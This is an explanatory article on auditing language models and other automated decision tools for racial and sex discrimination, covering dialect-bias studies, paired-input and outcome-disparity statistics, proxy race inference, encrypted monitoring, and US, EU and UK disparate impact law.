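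In one experiment, the models decided whether to convict a person of an unspecified crime, and the only evidence was a text the person had written. They convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. In another, the models chose between life imprisonment and death for a writer who had committed first-degree murder. They chose death 27.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 22.8% when it was in standard English. These figures are evidence that the models associate African American English with criminality, but they don't predict verdicts, because no court decides cases this way.

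Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and texts with deliberate errors, and concluded that a general bias against dialect or non-standard writing could not explain the results. The adjectives GPT-4 associated most strongly with African Americans were all positive when it was asked about them directly, but all negative when dialect was the only cue. An audit that relied on stated labels would have missed this bias.

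Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the conviction and sentencing experiments on current models. The closest follow-up, *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026), used the same 2,019 tweet pairs with Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4-series model. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. Tweets in African American English generally scored worse, though most differences were small to moderate when the models rated each tweet separately.

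The differences grew when the models were given both versions of a tweet together. For DeepSeek-V3, the standardised gap (the average difference divided by its standard deviation across pairs) rose by about half on average. Separate ratings may therefore understate the differences, so a lender that uses a model to rank applicants should test the ranking itself.

Newer models still show dialect bias. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* that GPT-5 Mini strongly associated dialect speakers with being uneducated. Larger models generally showed more bias than smaller ones from the same family.

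The quality of a dialect test depends on the translation. For the paired tweets, paid annotators translated real African American English into standard English. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) instead applied features from a documented list, such as leaving out "is" or using "ain't", to 35 short texts and kept the content identical. This method gives more control, but the resulting texts may not resemble how people write to a bank. In either case, a native speaker of the dialect should check the texts.

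### The person judged and the person typing

In the tests so far, the model assesses someone other than its user. An underwriting model reads a file from the lender, and the applicant doesn't interact with it. If the lender also has a chatbot on its website, the applicant is the user, and the chatbot might give different advice depending on who seems to be asking. Abeliuk and colleagues point out that a model could pass every test in which it assesses someone else and still give some users worse medical advice or more hesitant career guidance.

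A case study using Chilean first and last names tested how a user's name affects the answers of three models on nine kinds of task. The vocabulary, tone and content of the answers varied with the name, most consistently on questions about employment. This effect matters more as assistants begin to remember users between conversations, because a name given once can influence many later answers.

Auditors of a system used by a hospital or law firm need to specify whose group they are varying. In a hospital, for example, the doctor's name in the prompt signals the user's group, and the patient's name signals the group of the person being judged. A test that varies only one of these names does not show how the other affects the model's output.

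### Four cues for the same group

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether different cues lead to the same conclusion. It used 14.8 million prompts in which users asked for advice about their own health, salary or legal position. The model answered yes or no, or named a salary. The right answer never depended on the user's race or sex.

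The researchers indicated race by a first name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or a stated label. They took names from three databases, using the 50 most strongly associated with each combination of race and sex. The earlier conversations came from real people who had reported their group. A language model translated the text into dialect, and a native speaker reviewed the translations. The researchers tested Llama-3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2.

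Tonneau and colleagues measured how far adding a cue to each prompt shifted the answer, then compared cues for Black users by correlating their shifts across prompts. A correlation of 1 would mean that two cues shifted the answers in the same pattern. Names from different databases correlated at about 0.99, and names and stated labels at 0.84, but dialect correlated with the other cues at only about 0.49.

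Black and white versions of the same cue were much more alike (about 0.98) than different cues for the same race (about 0.66). Some of that similarity presumably comes from the added text, since a line about the user or an earlier conversation can change an answer whatever group it indicates. An auditor should therefore compare a Black name with a white name rather than with a prompt that has no name.

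The choice of cue also affected which group appeared to do better. For race, at least two cues pointed in opposite directions by more than chance would explain in eight of the nine combinations of three tasks and three models. Tonneau and colleagues also compared each cue with the direction that most cues gave for the same combination. A single cue disagreed with the majority in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for sex. These percentages don't measure error, because the majority may be wrong. Many of the gaps were also small, especially for names, and could easily reverse.

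This is partly because models often did not identify the user's race. When asked to infer it from the same prompts, GPT-5.2 correctly identified Black users 99% of the time from a label, between 9% and 36% of the time from a name, and about 10% of the time from dialect. When given earlier conversations, every model answered correctly less than 2% of the time. Models could answer "unknown", so some of these failures may have been caution.

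A cue can also affect a model's answer without the model identifying the user's group. OLMo2-7B never inferred from African American English that a user was Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed the other models' answers. The translations into African American English had a lower reading level, and reading level predicted the answers in all nine combinations of model and task. People who write that way would still be treated differently, but the auditor should describe the result as a response to dialect and leave open whether race explains it.

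No cue reliably produces the largest gap between groups. A stated label affected GPT-4 Turbo's mortgage decisions much more than a name did, while dialect revealed negative stereotypes in GPT-4 that direct questions did not. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several cues that real users would give and reporting each result separately. For the lender's underwriting model, the obvious choices are the applicant's name, address and writing style. Stating the applicant's race would be an additional stress test.

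### The objection to counterfactual race

Some scholars, including the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019), object that a paired-input test rests on an incoherent idea. On this view, no one could change a person's race and leave the rest of the person unchanged. Race has influenced where applicants grew up, which schools they attended and how much their parents could lend them, and much of this is part of what it means to belong to a racial group in the United States. A Black applicant with exactly the same file as a white applicant is therefore not the same person with a different race.

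The usual reply is that the test measures only whether the model's answer changes when the auditor changes a word in a document, and changing a word is a coherent thing to do. A lender that denies an application under one name and approves the same application under another has a problem, whatever race is. The test also fits disparate treatment, which concerns how a decision-maker responds to an individual.

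The reply works for that question, but the objection still matters in practice because the auditor has to decide which facts to hold fixed. If the auditor changes the name but leaves a historically Black college on the file, the "white" version still contains a cue that the applicant is Black. If the auditor changes the college too, the model may be responding to the college's reputation. Some combinations are also so unusual that the model may treat the file as odd or recognise it as a test.

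The narrower question also omits a large part of racial inequality in lending. In 2026 slides on the mortgage study, Bowen, Price and colleagues report on 1,000 actual loans, this time with the borrowers' real credit scores. With race hidden, GPT-4 Turbo suggested rates that averaged 30 basis points higher for Black borrowers than for white borrowers. Adjusting for credit score, debt and the size of the loan relative to the property's value reduced the gap to about 6 basis points, which chance could explain. When the prompt included the borrower's race, the unadjusted gap rose to 68 basis points.

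Disclosing race therefore added nearly 40 basis points, close to the 35 that the paired-input test had found on the other set of loans. The test could not have detected the 30 basis points present before race was disclosed, because both versions of a file contain the same credit score and debts.

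## Unequal outcomes and how they are measured

An outcome disparity is a difference in results between real groups of people, such as the 30 basis point gap between Black and white borrowers in the mortgage study, which appeared even with race hidden from the model. An auditor measures it across everyone who applied, using only the decisions and each person's group. Disparate impact means that a practice causes such a disparity without sufficient justification. Laws differ on whether disparate impact is illegal without intent.

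An outcome disparity can exist when a paired-input test finds nothing. Suppose the lender's model ignores names but approves 80% of applicants with higher incomes and 30% of those with lower incomes:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 240 of 300 approved (80%) | 120 of 150 approved (80%) |
| Lower income | 60 of 200 approved (30%) | 105 of 350 approved (30%) |
| All applicants | 300 of 500 approved (60%) | 225 of 500 approved (45%) |

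In this case, changing the name on a file never changes the decision, but group B's approval rate is 15 percentage points lower because more of its members have low incomes.

Approval rates can also be equal even when the model penalizes one group's names. Suppose group B's files are slightly stronger, so that with names removed the model would approve 63% of them and 60% of group A's. If a group B name lowers the approval rate by 3 points, both groups end up at 60%. A paired-input test would still find the 3-point penalty.

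Hiding names may do little to reduce unequal outcomes. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and sex from applications for teaching jobs, the gaps between groups in GPT-3.5's recommendations barely changed. A simple statistical model could still predict the applicants' race and sex quite accurately from what remained.

### Rates, ratios and scores

The selection rate is the share of a group that gets the favourable outcome:

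selection rate = favourable outcomes / people in the group

For the lender this is the approval rate, 60% for group A and 45% for group B. Subtracting one from the other gives the rate difference, 15 points, which *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) calls the statistical parity difference. Dividing gives the impact ratio:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate = 45% / 60% = 0.75

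Some models return a score instead of a decision. The auditor can then compare the groups' average scores:

standardised mean difference = (mean of group A − mean of group B) / pooled standard deviation

The pooled standard deviation is the typical spread of scores within a group. It is the square root of the average of the two groups' variances, weighted by group size. If group A averages 64 points and group B 60, with a standard deviation of 16 in each, the standardised difference is 4/16 = 0.25.

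This figure allows comparison between models that use different scales, but it doesn't measure how many people are denied a loan, which depends on the cut-off. If both groups' scores follow a bell curve, a cut-off of 40 approves 93% of group A and 89% of group B, for an impact ratio of 0.96. The ratio falls to 0.84 at a cut-off of 60 and 0.67 at 80.

In real data, the cut-off can change which group does better. When Gaebler and colleagues counted only GPT-3.5's top score of 5 as a recommendation to hire, the model recommended Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants. Counting scores of 4 as well reversed the order, and adding 3s nearly closed the gap. The sample was too small for precise estimates, but an auditor who chose the cut-off after seeing such results could report an advantage for either side or almost no gap, so the right cut-off is the one the live system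 uses.

### The four-fifths rule in three cases

The four-fifths rule comes from the 1978 US federal guidelines on employee selection. Under the text reproduced in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), federal agencies will generally regard an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, and will generally not regard a higher ratio as such evidence. Auditors have since applied the rule to lending and other fields.

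The usual companion to the ratio is a z-test, which checks whether chance could explain the difference between two selection rates:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here s₁ and s₂ are the selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, and p is the selection rate of both groups combined. A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 0.05 level. For the lender, p is 525/1,000 = 0.525, the denominator is 0.0316, and z is 0.15/0.0316, or about 4.7.

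The table sets this result beside two others:

| | 500 per group | 20 per group | 20,000 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rates | 60% and 45% | 60% and 45% | 95% and 93% |
| Rate difference | 15 points | 15 points | 2 points |
| 95% interval for the difference | 8.9 to 21.1 | −15.6 to 45.6 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| Impact ratio | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| z | 4.7 | 0.95 | 8.4 |
| Denial rates | 40% and 55% | 40% and 55% | 5% and 7% |
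| Ratio of denial rates | 1.38 | 1.38 | 1.40 |

With 500 applicants per group, the ratio shows a large gap and the z-test shows that chance is a very unlikely explanation, so the lender has to look for the cause.

With 20 applicants per group, the ratio is still 0.75, but it now compares only 12 approvals with 9. One more approval in group B would raise it to 0.83. Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups better than the z-test, gives a p-value of about 0.53. The auditor cannot conclude that the lender treats the groups differently, or that it treats them alike, since the confidence interval includes a gap of 45 percentage points. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the federal guidelines suggest looking at a longer period or at the same procedure used elsewhere.

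With 20,000 applicants per group, the lender easily passes with a ratio of 0.98, although the difference is far too large to be explained by chance. A statistically significant difference isn't necessarily important. *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023) uses the ratio because even minor differences become significant with thousands of applicants. But this difference is not trivial, since the lender denied 1,400 people in group B and 1,000 in group A. Group B's denial rate is 1.4 times group A's, about the same as in the first case, which failed the rule.

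The four-fifths rule is very lenient when approval rates are high and strict when they are low. If the best-treated group has a 95% approval rate, another group passes until its rate drops below 76%, even though the lender is then denying its members almost five times as often. Rates of 2% and 1.5% fail because their ratio is 0.75, though they differ by only half a percentage point.

Under the guidelines, a difference small enough to meet the 0.8 threshold can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant. Software that returns "pass" at 0.8 omits that part of the rule. An audit report should give both groups' counts, the rate difference with its confidence interval, the impact ratio and the denial rates, so that readers can judge the size of the disparity.

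### Which decisions to count

The lender's model can also refer an application to a human underwriter. Suppose it approves 60% of group A, refers 20% and denies 20%, while it approves 45% of group B, refers 35% and denies 20%. Counting only approvals as favourable gives an impact ratio of 0.75, but counting referrals as favourable too gives 1.0. The auditor should report both ratios and follow the referred applications to the final decision.

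A model that only writes summaries or advice has no approval rate to compare, so the outcome to measure is the decision that people or other software make with its text. Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, showed that a model can perform equally well on every group's material and still lead to fewer Black and Hispanic job candidates being selected than white ones.

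Combining many kinds of decision can hide a disparity. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 4.2 million real job applications to 156 employers, all screened by the vendor pymetrics. The vendor's models were not language models. They scored applicants only on how they played online games, so a paired-input test with names would have found no difference in scores.

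Overall, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Bommasani and colleagues also analyzed each position separately. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 10.6% had a ratio below 0.8 and a gap that was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. These positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. If the models had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the best-treated group, another 11,513 applications would have gone forward. These disparities remained even though pymetrics tried to remove them from every model it built.

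The lender should also calculate its ratios separately for each product that has its own prompt or policy, such as car loans or home improvement loans. Each split leaves fewer applicants per group and increases the number of tests to correct for, so it makes sense to choose the splits in advance.

### Adjusting for income or severity

An auditor cannot tell what caused a disparity from the raw figures alone. To see how much of it comes from a legitimate factor, the auditor can compare people who are alike in that factor. In the lender's first table, approval rates are equal within each income band, so adjusting for income reduces the gap from 15 points to zero.

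To account for several factors at once, auditors usually fit a logistic regression, which predicts each person's odds of approval from income, debts, credit score and group. The coefficient on group estimates the gap between people in different groups whose other factors are the same. A hospital can control for the severity of patients' conditions in the same way.

Adjusting for relevant factors often changes a measured gap substantially. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, found that recorded risk factors explain most of the racial gap in US mortgage denials. A gap of 1 to 2 percentage points remained, and at least some of it came from risk factors missing from the data. Leaving out a relevant factor can create the appearance of discrimination where there is none, a problem known as omitted-variable bias.

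Adjusting for too much creates the opposite problem. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court considered an employer that required a high school diploma for promotion. The rule shut out many Black employees and had little to do with job performance. A regression that compared only people with the same schooling would have shown a smaller racial gap, or none, because the diploma rule caused the disparity. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) calls this included-variable bias. For the lender, adjusting for income is appropriate only to the extent that income helps predict repayment.

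Jung and colleagues propose adjusting for risk alone. Applied to the lender, their method has three steps:

1. Use past loans to estimate each applicant's probability of repaying, from all the available information.
2. Compare the groups' approval rates among applicants with the same estimated probability.
3. Check how much the result would change if underwriters had also relied on something that the records omit.

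One study used 2.2 million police stops in New York City to test a method that compares people equally likely to be carrying a weapon. Officers there may frisk a person they suspect of being armed. Black pedestrians' odds of being frisked (the chance of being frisked divided by the chance of not being frisked) were about 1.7 times those of white pedestrians. The ratio fell to about 1.2 after adjustment for every recorded factor, but rose to about 2 among people equally likely to be carrying a weapon. The adjustment for every factor had included some, such as "furtive movements", that correlated with race but did little to predict whether someone had a weapon.

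Lending is difficult to audit because a lender learns who repays only among the people it approved. Hospitals have a similar problem measuring severity. If triage nurses underrate some patients' pain, adjusting for the nurses' ratings removes part of the disparity that the audit is meant to find. Auditors should therefore report both the raw and adjusted gaps and justify each factor they adjust for.

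### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

Even a justified practice may have a less discriminatory alternative, meaning one that serves the same business purpose with a smaller disparity. Courts and regulators have differed on whether the alternative must be equally effective, according to *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025). *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses a strict definition, requiring the alternative to be at least as accurate for both groups and at least as fair, and strictly better in one of these respects. It also provides a statistical test of whether such an alternative exists.

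A firm can often find a fairer model that is just as accurate, because many different models can reach the same accuracy. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) found that the fairest models in an equally accurate set were far fairer than models picked at random from that set. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) uses mortgage lending to show how a firm can search across different types of model as well as within one type.

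These methods assume that the firm trains its own model. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) notes that straightforward searches need the trained model, much of its training data, or both. A lender that rents a language model has neither, but it can change the prompt, the model version and the cut-off. For example, four prompts, three versions and five cut-offs make 60 combinations, but the lender needs only 12 sets of scores because it can apply all five cut-offs to each set.

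*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes a procedure the lender could use. The firm sets a minimum accuracy, discards every candidate model below it and looks for the smallest disparity among the rest. The lender could measure accuracy by how well the scores predict repayment on past loans.

The winning combination then needs a new test on files the search did not use, because the best of 60 results is partly luck. With 500 applicants per group, the measured gap has a standard error of about 3 points. If all 60 combinations had a true gap of 15 points and their errors were independent, the smallest measured gap would be about 8 points. Running every combination on the same files makes their errors more alike, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

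The same work also allows the search to end when the expected benefit of testing one more candidate no longer exceeds the cost. If a test costs €200 and the lender values each one-point reduction in the gap at €5,000, it can stop once it expects the next candidate to reduce the gap by less than 0.04 points. The weakness of this rule is that the lender decides what a point is worth, so a low valuation would justify a very short search.

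There is little published evidence on prompts as alternatives. Bowen et al. and Agarwal et al. tested anti-bias instructions, with mixed results. Both studies varied only a racial cue and kept finances identical, so neither shows that a prompt can reduce a disparity that comes from differences in income.

The lender has to apply the same cut-off to everyone, because a lower cut-off for group B would itself be disparate treatment. It should also repeat the paired-input test on the chosen combination, in case the new prompt narrows the gap by favouring certain names.

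### Inferring a group that nobody recorded

All these calculations require data on each person's group, which many organisations do not have. US law requires lenders to collect applicants' race and ethnicity for mortgages but generally bars them from doing so for other credit, including the personal loans in the running example.

Where the law allows it, the most direct way to learn which group people belong to is to ask them, but many don't answer. In the pymetrics data, 62% of applicants did not report belonging to one of the four racial groups studied. Bommasani and colleagues think they undercounted adverse impact as a result, partly because their analysis left out positions with fewer than 30 applicants of known race.

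The common substitute in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which infers race from surname and address. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the formula:

P(race | surname, place) = P(race | surname) × P(place | race) / (sum of the same product over all races)

Suppose 50% of people with an applicant's surname are Black, 45% are white and 5% belong to other groups. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 2 in every 10,000 Black Americans, 0.5 in every 10,000 white Americans and 1 in every 10,000 others. Multiplying each group's surname share by its neighbourhood rate gives products in the proportions 1.0, 0.225 and 0.05, so the probability that the applicant is Black is 1.0/1.275, or about 78%.

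*STRATA* (2025) reports an overall error rate of 15.1% for the method among Florida voters. The method often mislabels minority residents of affluent neighbourhoods as white. Xin and colleagues tested a version that also uses first names on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race. It correctly labelled 91% of white voters but only 65% of Black voters, and it mislabelled 32% of Black voters as white.

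Errors on this scale can change an audit's result. The lender's true approval rates are 60% for white applicants and 45% for Black applicants. If the method mixed up the two groups as it did in North Carolina, about 23% of the applicants it labelled Black would be white, and about 11% of those it labelled white would be Black. If the mislabelled people were typical of their own group, the measured approval rates would be 58.3% and 48.4%. The gap would shrink from 15 points to 10, and the impact ratio would rise from 0.75 to 0.83, which passes the four-fifths rule.

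Errors in inferred race can also make a gap look larger, because mislabelled people are not always typical of their group. Xin and colleagues compared average car insurance premiums for a standard driver, which varied only with postcode, age and sex. Based on the race voters had reported, premiums were $2.66 a month higher for Black voters than for white voters. Random mislabelling would have reduced this gap to about $1.71, but with inferred race it was $3.42. Voters' addresses had influenced both their inferred race and their premiums.

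*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) presents a correction that reduced the error in estimated racial disparities by up to 84% in a test on party registration. The correction assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and share other recorded traits. If a language model's input includes the applicant's name, the surname itself could affect the output, which would violate that assumption. A paired-input test that changes only the surname can check for this.

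Outside the United States, census tables suitable for inferring ethnicity from names often do not exist. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026) proposes using language models instead, since these models need no labelled data for each country. An auditor who does this should not use the model being audited, because the same associations could influence both its ethnicity labels and its decisions.

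### Monitoring with encrypted data

Nobody needs to infer people's demographic group if they will disclose it to someone other than the organisation that judges them. In *Co-designing for Compliance*, He, Baranowska and colleagues (2026) worked with a large European job platform to design a system for this kind of disclosure in hiring. In their reading of EU law, monitoring a live system with sensitive data such as ethnicity requires freely given consent, which an employer can hardly obtain from applicants who fear rejection.

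In their design, applicants learn the hiring decision first. An independent third party then asks whether they will share their data. It splits each answer into two numbers that are meaningless alone, keeps one, sends the other to the employer, and deletes the original. Applicants who decline get a dummy value, so the employer cannot tell who took part.

An employer and a third party can count the women among job applicants without identifying them. For example, three applicants have the values 1, 0 and 1, where 1 means a woman. The third party draws the random numbers 52, 17 and 88 and adds them to the values, so the employer receives 53, 17 and 89. The third party keeps −52, −17 and −88. The employer's numbers add up to 159 and the third party's to −157, which sum to 2, the number of women. Neither party can tell which applicants are women. The general technique is called multi-party computation,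 and the full system uses further encrypted steps to combine group membership with scores and hiring decisions.

The platform ran the system on 1,778,532 applications, which took about 46 minutes. In a separate check on synthetic data, the encrypted results matched ordinary calculations almost exactly. However, the platform itself acted as the third party and used only age and sex, which some candidates had already provided. The trial therefore shows that the calculation works at scale, but it did not test whether applicants would share their ethnicity or religion.

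The privacy guarantee holds only if the employer and the third party do not pool their numbers. Very small groups also need protection, because a published approval rate for a group of one reveals that person's result. He and colleagues recommend minimum group sizes and confidence intervals for every figure. They also warn that people who volunteer their data may differ from those who don't. If rejected applicants from one group rarely take part, the system will overstate that group's selection rate, even if the encrypted arithmetic is accurate.

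## Whether unequal outcomes are unlawful without intent

Some laws accept a gap like the lender's 60% against 45%, which came from incomes alone, while others require the lender to justify it. A disparate impact claim has four steps:

1. The organisation applies a neutral practice to everyone, such as a minimum income, a prompt or a cut-off score.
2. The practice causes a disparity between groups.
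3. The organisation can defend the practice by showing that it serves a real need, for example that income predicts repayment.
4. The claim can still succeed if a less discriminatory alternative would serve that need.

Even where such claims are possible, then, a gap alone does not break the law.

### From *Griggs* to the 1991 Act

The doctrine comes from *Griggs*, the case about the diploma rule. The employer, a power company, accepted a passing score on a general intelligence test instead of a diploma. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court still ruled against the company under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law against employment discrimination.

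In 1978 four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the source of the four-fifths rule. The guidelines treat a hiring procedure with an adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it by gathering evidence that it measures or predicts job performance. An employer could validate a language model's ratings of applicants by comparing the ratings of those hired with their later performance.

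The Supreme Court made disparate-impact claims harder to win in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989). Workers had to identify the specific practice that caused a disparity and persuade the court that the employer's justification failed. In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress kept the first requirement but made the employer prove that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". If the employer proves this, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative with less disparate impact.

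### Indirect discrimination in the EU and UK

The EU's Race Equality Directive prohibits apparently neutral practices that would put people of a particular ethnic origin at a disadvantage, unless they are an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The directive covers loans and healthcare as well as jobs. EU law also prohibits such indirect discrimination by age, disability, religion or sexual orientation, but only in employment and training, so borrowers and patients depend on national law for protection on those grounds. The UK's Equality Act allows such practices only if they are a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

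Neither law has a numerical threshold like the four-fifths rule. Both require the organisation to prove its justification, and the defence can fail if a less discriminatory method would have worked. Under US employment law, the claimant must identify that alternative.

*Essop v Home Office* (2017) concerned a skills test that some Home Office staff had to pass for promotion. The pass rate for ethnic minority candidates was about 40% of the rate for white candidates, and nobody could explain the difference. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants had to show that the test put their group at a disadvantage, but not why. On that reasoning, a bank could not defend its language model by saying that no one knows how the model reaches its answers.

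### The Justice Department's case against liability for effects

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the case against the doctrine. The office, part of the Justice Department, gives legal advice to the executive branch. It issued the opinion on 9 June at the request of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. The argument has five premises:

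1. The Constitution guarantees equal treatment by the government, not equal results.
2. Nearly every job requirement or hiring process has a disparate impact on some group.
3. If employers are liable for effects alone, they have a reason to watch racial outcomes and change their decisions because of them.
4. Changing a decision in order to alter the racial balance is intentional discrimination against the people who lose out, even if the new rule is neutral on its face.
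5. The government may not pressure employers into discrimination that it could not practise itself, except under conditions that few laws meet.

The office concludes that the EEOC's reading of Title VII is unconstitutional. It would keep the statute but use disparities only to detect intentional discrimination, so employers would be liable only when the circumstances strongly suggest intent. The Supreme Court read part of the Voting Rights Act similarly in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026).

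The opinion's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better and the city feared a disparate impact claim. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results was itself disparate treatment, because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for believing that using them would have made it liable.

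The office would limit disparate impact claims in three ways. First, an employer would need to show only that its practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose. Background checks, aptitude tests and diploma requirements would be presumed to qualify, and only practices with no plausible connection to the job could lead to liability. Second, plaintiffs would have to identify the specific practice and, from their first court filing, give facts that plausibly show it caused the disparity. Third, they would have to prove that an alternative is equally effective after accounting for its cost. If that is reasonably debatable, the employer's judgement would stand.

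| | Title VII since 1991 | Office of Legal Counsel | EU and UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Claimant shows that a specific practice caused the disparity | Same, with supporting facts from the first filing | Claimant shows that the practice disadvantages the group, but need not show why |
| Justification | Employer proves business necessity | Employer shows a reasonable link to a valid purpose | Organisation proves that the practice is proportionate |
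| Alternative | Claimant shows one that the employer refuses to adopt | Claimant proves that it is equally effective and no more costly | Organisation's defence can fail if a less harmful method would do |

These conditions would be hard to meet in a case about a language model, because a rejected applicant rarely knows which prompt or cut-off the employer used, let alone whether another prompt would have worked as well. Under the opinion, statistics can still be one piece of evidence of intentional discrimination. The opinion takes no position on age discrimination, which falls under a different statute.

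### Replies to the opinion

Former EEOC leaders, including former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal on 1 July, summarised in Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). They argue that Title VII has always covered more than intentional discrimination, because since 1964 it has prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. They also say that *Callais* concerned the deliberate use of race in drawing voting districts and has little bearing on hiring.

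They object that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence in *Ricci* by Justice Antonin Scalia that no other justice joined. The majority in that case dealt with the conflict between the two kinds of discrimination by requiring strong evidence before an employer takes race-based action. The criticism is fair, but the majority expressly left the constitutional question open. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act but warned that liability based on statistics alone would raise serious constitutional questions. Precedent therefore goes against the opinion's reading of the statute but does not settle whether the statute is constitutional. No court appears to have ruled on the opinion itself.

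The former officials also say that the Office of Legal Counsel offers no evidence for its claim that liability pushes employers into race-based decisions. That pressure depends largely on how hard it is to justify a practice. An employer that can easily show that its test predicts performance can keep the test and has little reason to adjust the results. The office replies that validation is a heavy burden, since the Uniform Guidelines list 34 "essential" items of documentation for a study of whether a test predicts performance. This is a reason to simplify validation, but a weaker reason to presume that diploma requirements are job-related, given that the Supreme Court rejected one in *Griggs*. The office suggests that intent was a real possibility in that case too, because the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect.

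Supporters of disparate impact doctrine also defend it as a way to find discrimination that is hard to see. Fourteen state attorneys general argue in the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that examining effects can expose both disguised intent and unconscious prejudice. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026), a civil rights group, welcomed the guidance and said the disparate impact standard makes civil rights enforcement effective.

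The strongest argument against requiring intent may be that, with language models, there is often no intent to find. Suppose an employer rents a model that marks down applicants for a turn of phrase common in one group. Neither the employer nor the provider chose that rule, so an investigator would find no motive, but the applicants would still lose the jobs. A paired-input test that changed only the applicants' names might also miss the problem. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Burrows argues that any screening tool should be judged by the same standard, which is whether it measures what the job requires.

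### What has changed in US federal law

Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, made it US policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible", according to DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition*. An executive order directs federal agencies but cannot repeal a statute. The result is a split between what agencies enforce and what people can still sue over:

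| Law | Where it applies | Federal agencies | Private claims about effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII | Employment | The EEOC no longer brings disparate impact cases | Still possible |
| Fair Housing Act | Housing, including mortgages | The housing department proposes to remove its rule | Still possible |
| Title VI | Organisations that receive federal funds, including most hospitals | The justice, health and education departments have removed effects from their rules | Not possible since 2001 |

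The EEOC stopped investigating complaints based solely on disparate impact at the end of September 2025. Mondaq's *Disparate Impact Divergent Paths* reports that the agency has also said it will not start or continue such lawsuits. But workers can still sue, and Husch Blackwell advises employers to keep applying the established framework because the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion does not bind courts.

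At the end of June 2026, the EEOC rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action and a related part of its compliance manual. The Uniform Guidelines are a separate document and were still in effect when the Office of Legal Counsel called them unlawful. The EEOC has sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, but it does not appear to have rescinded them. The federal personnel office, OPM, has already removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its hiring regulations. Rescission would end the four-fifths rule's status as federal guidance, though some states have formally adopted the guidelines, according to DCI Consulting. In October the EEOC also voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on applicants' criminal records, as Colvin (2026) reported in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction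 and arrest record guidance*.

Title VI bars discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that individuals can sue under it only for intentional discrimination, which left claims based on effects to the agencies. The Justice Department removed such claims from its rules in December 2025. The health and education departments did the same in 2026, according to KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) and ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) respectively. Where an agency has dropped its rule, nobody can now bring a Title VI claim based on effects alone.

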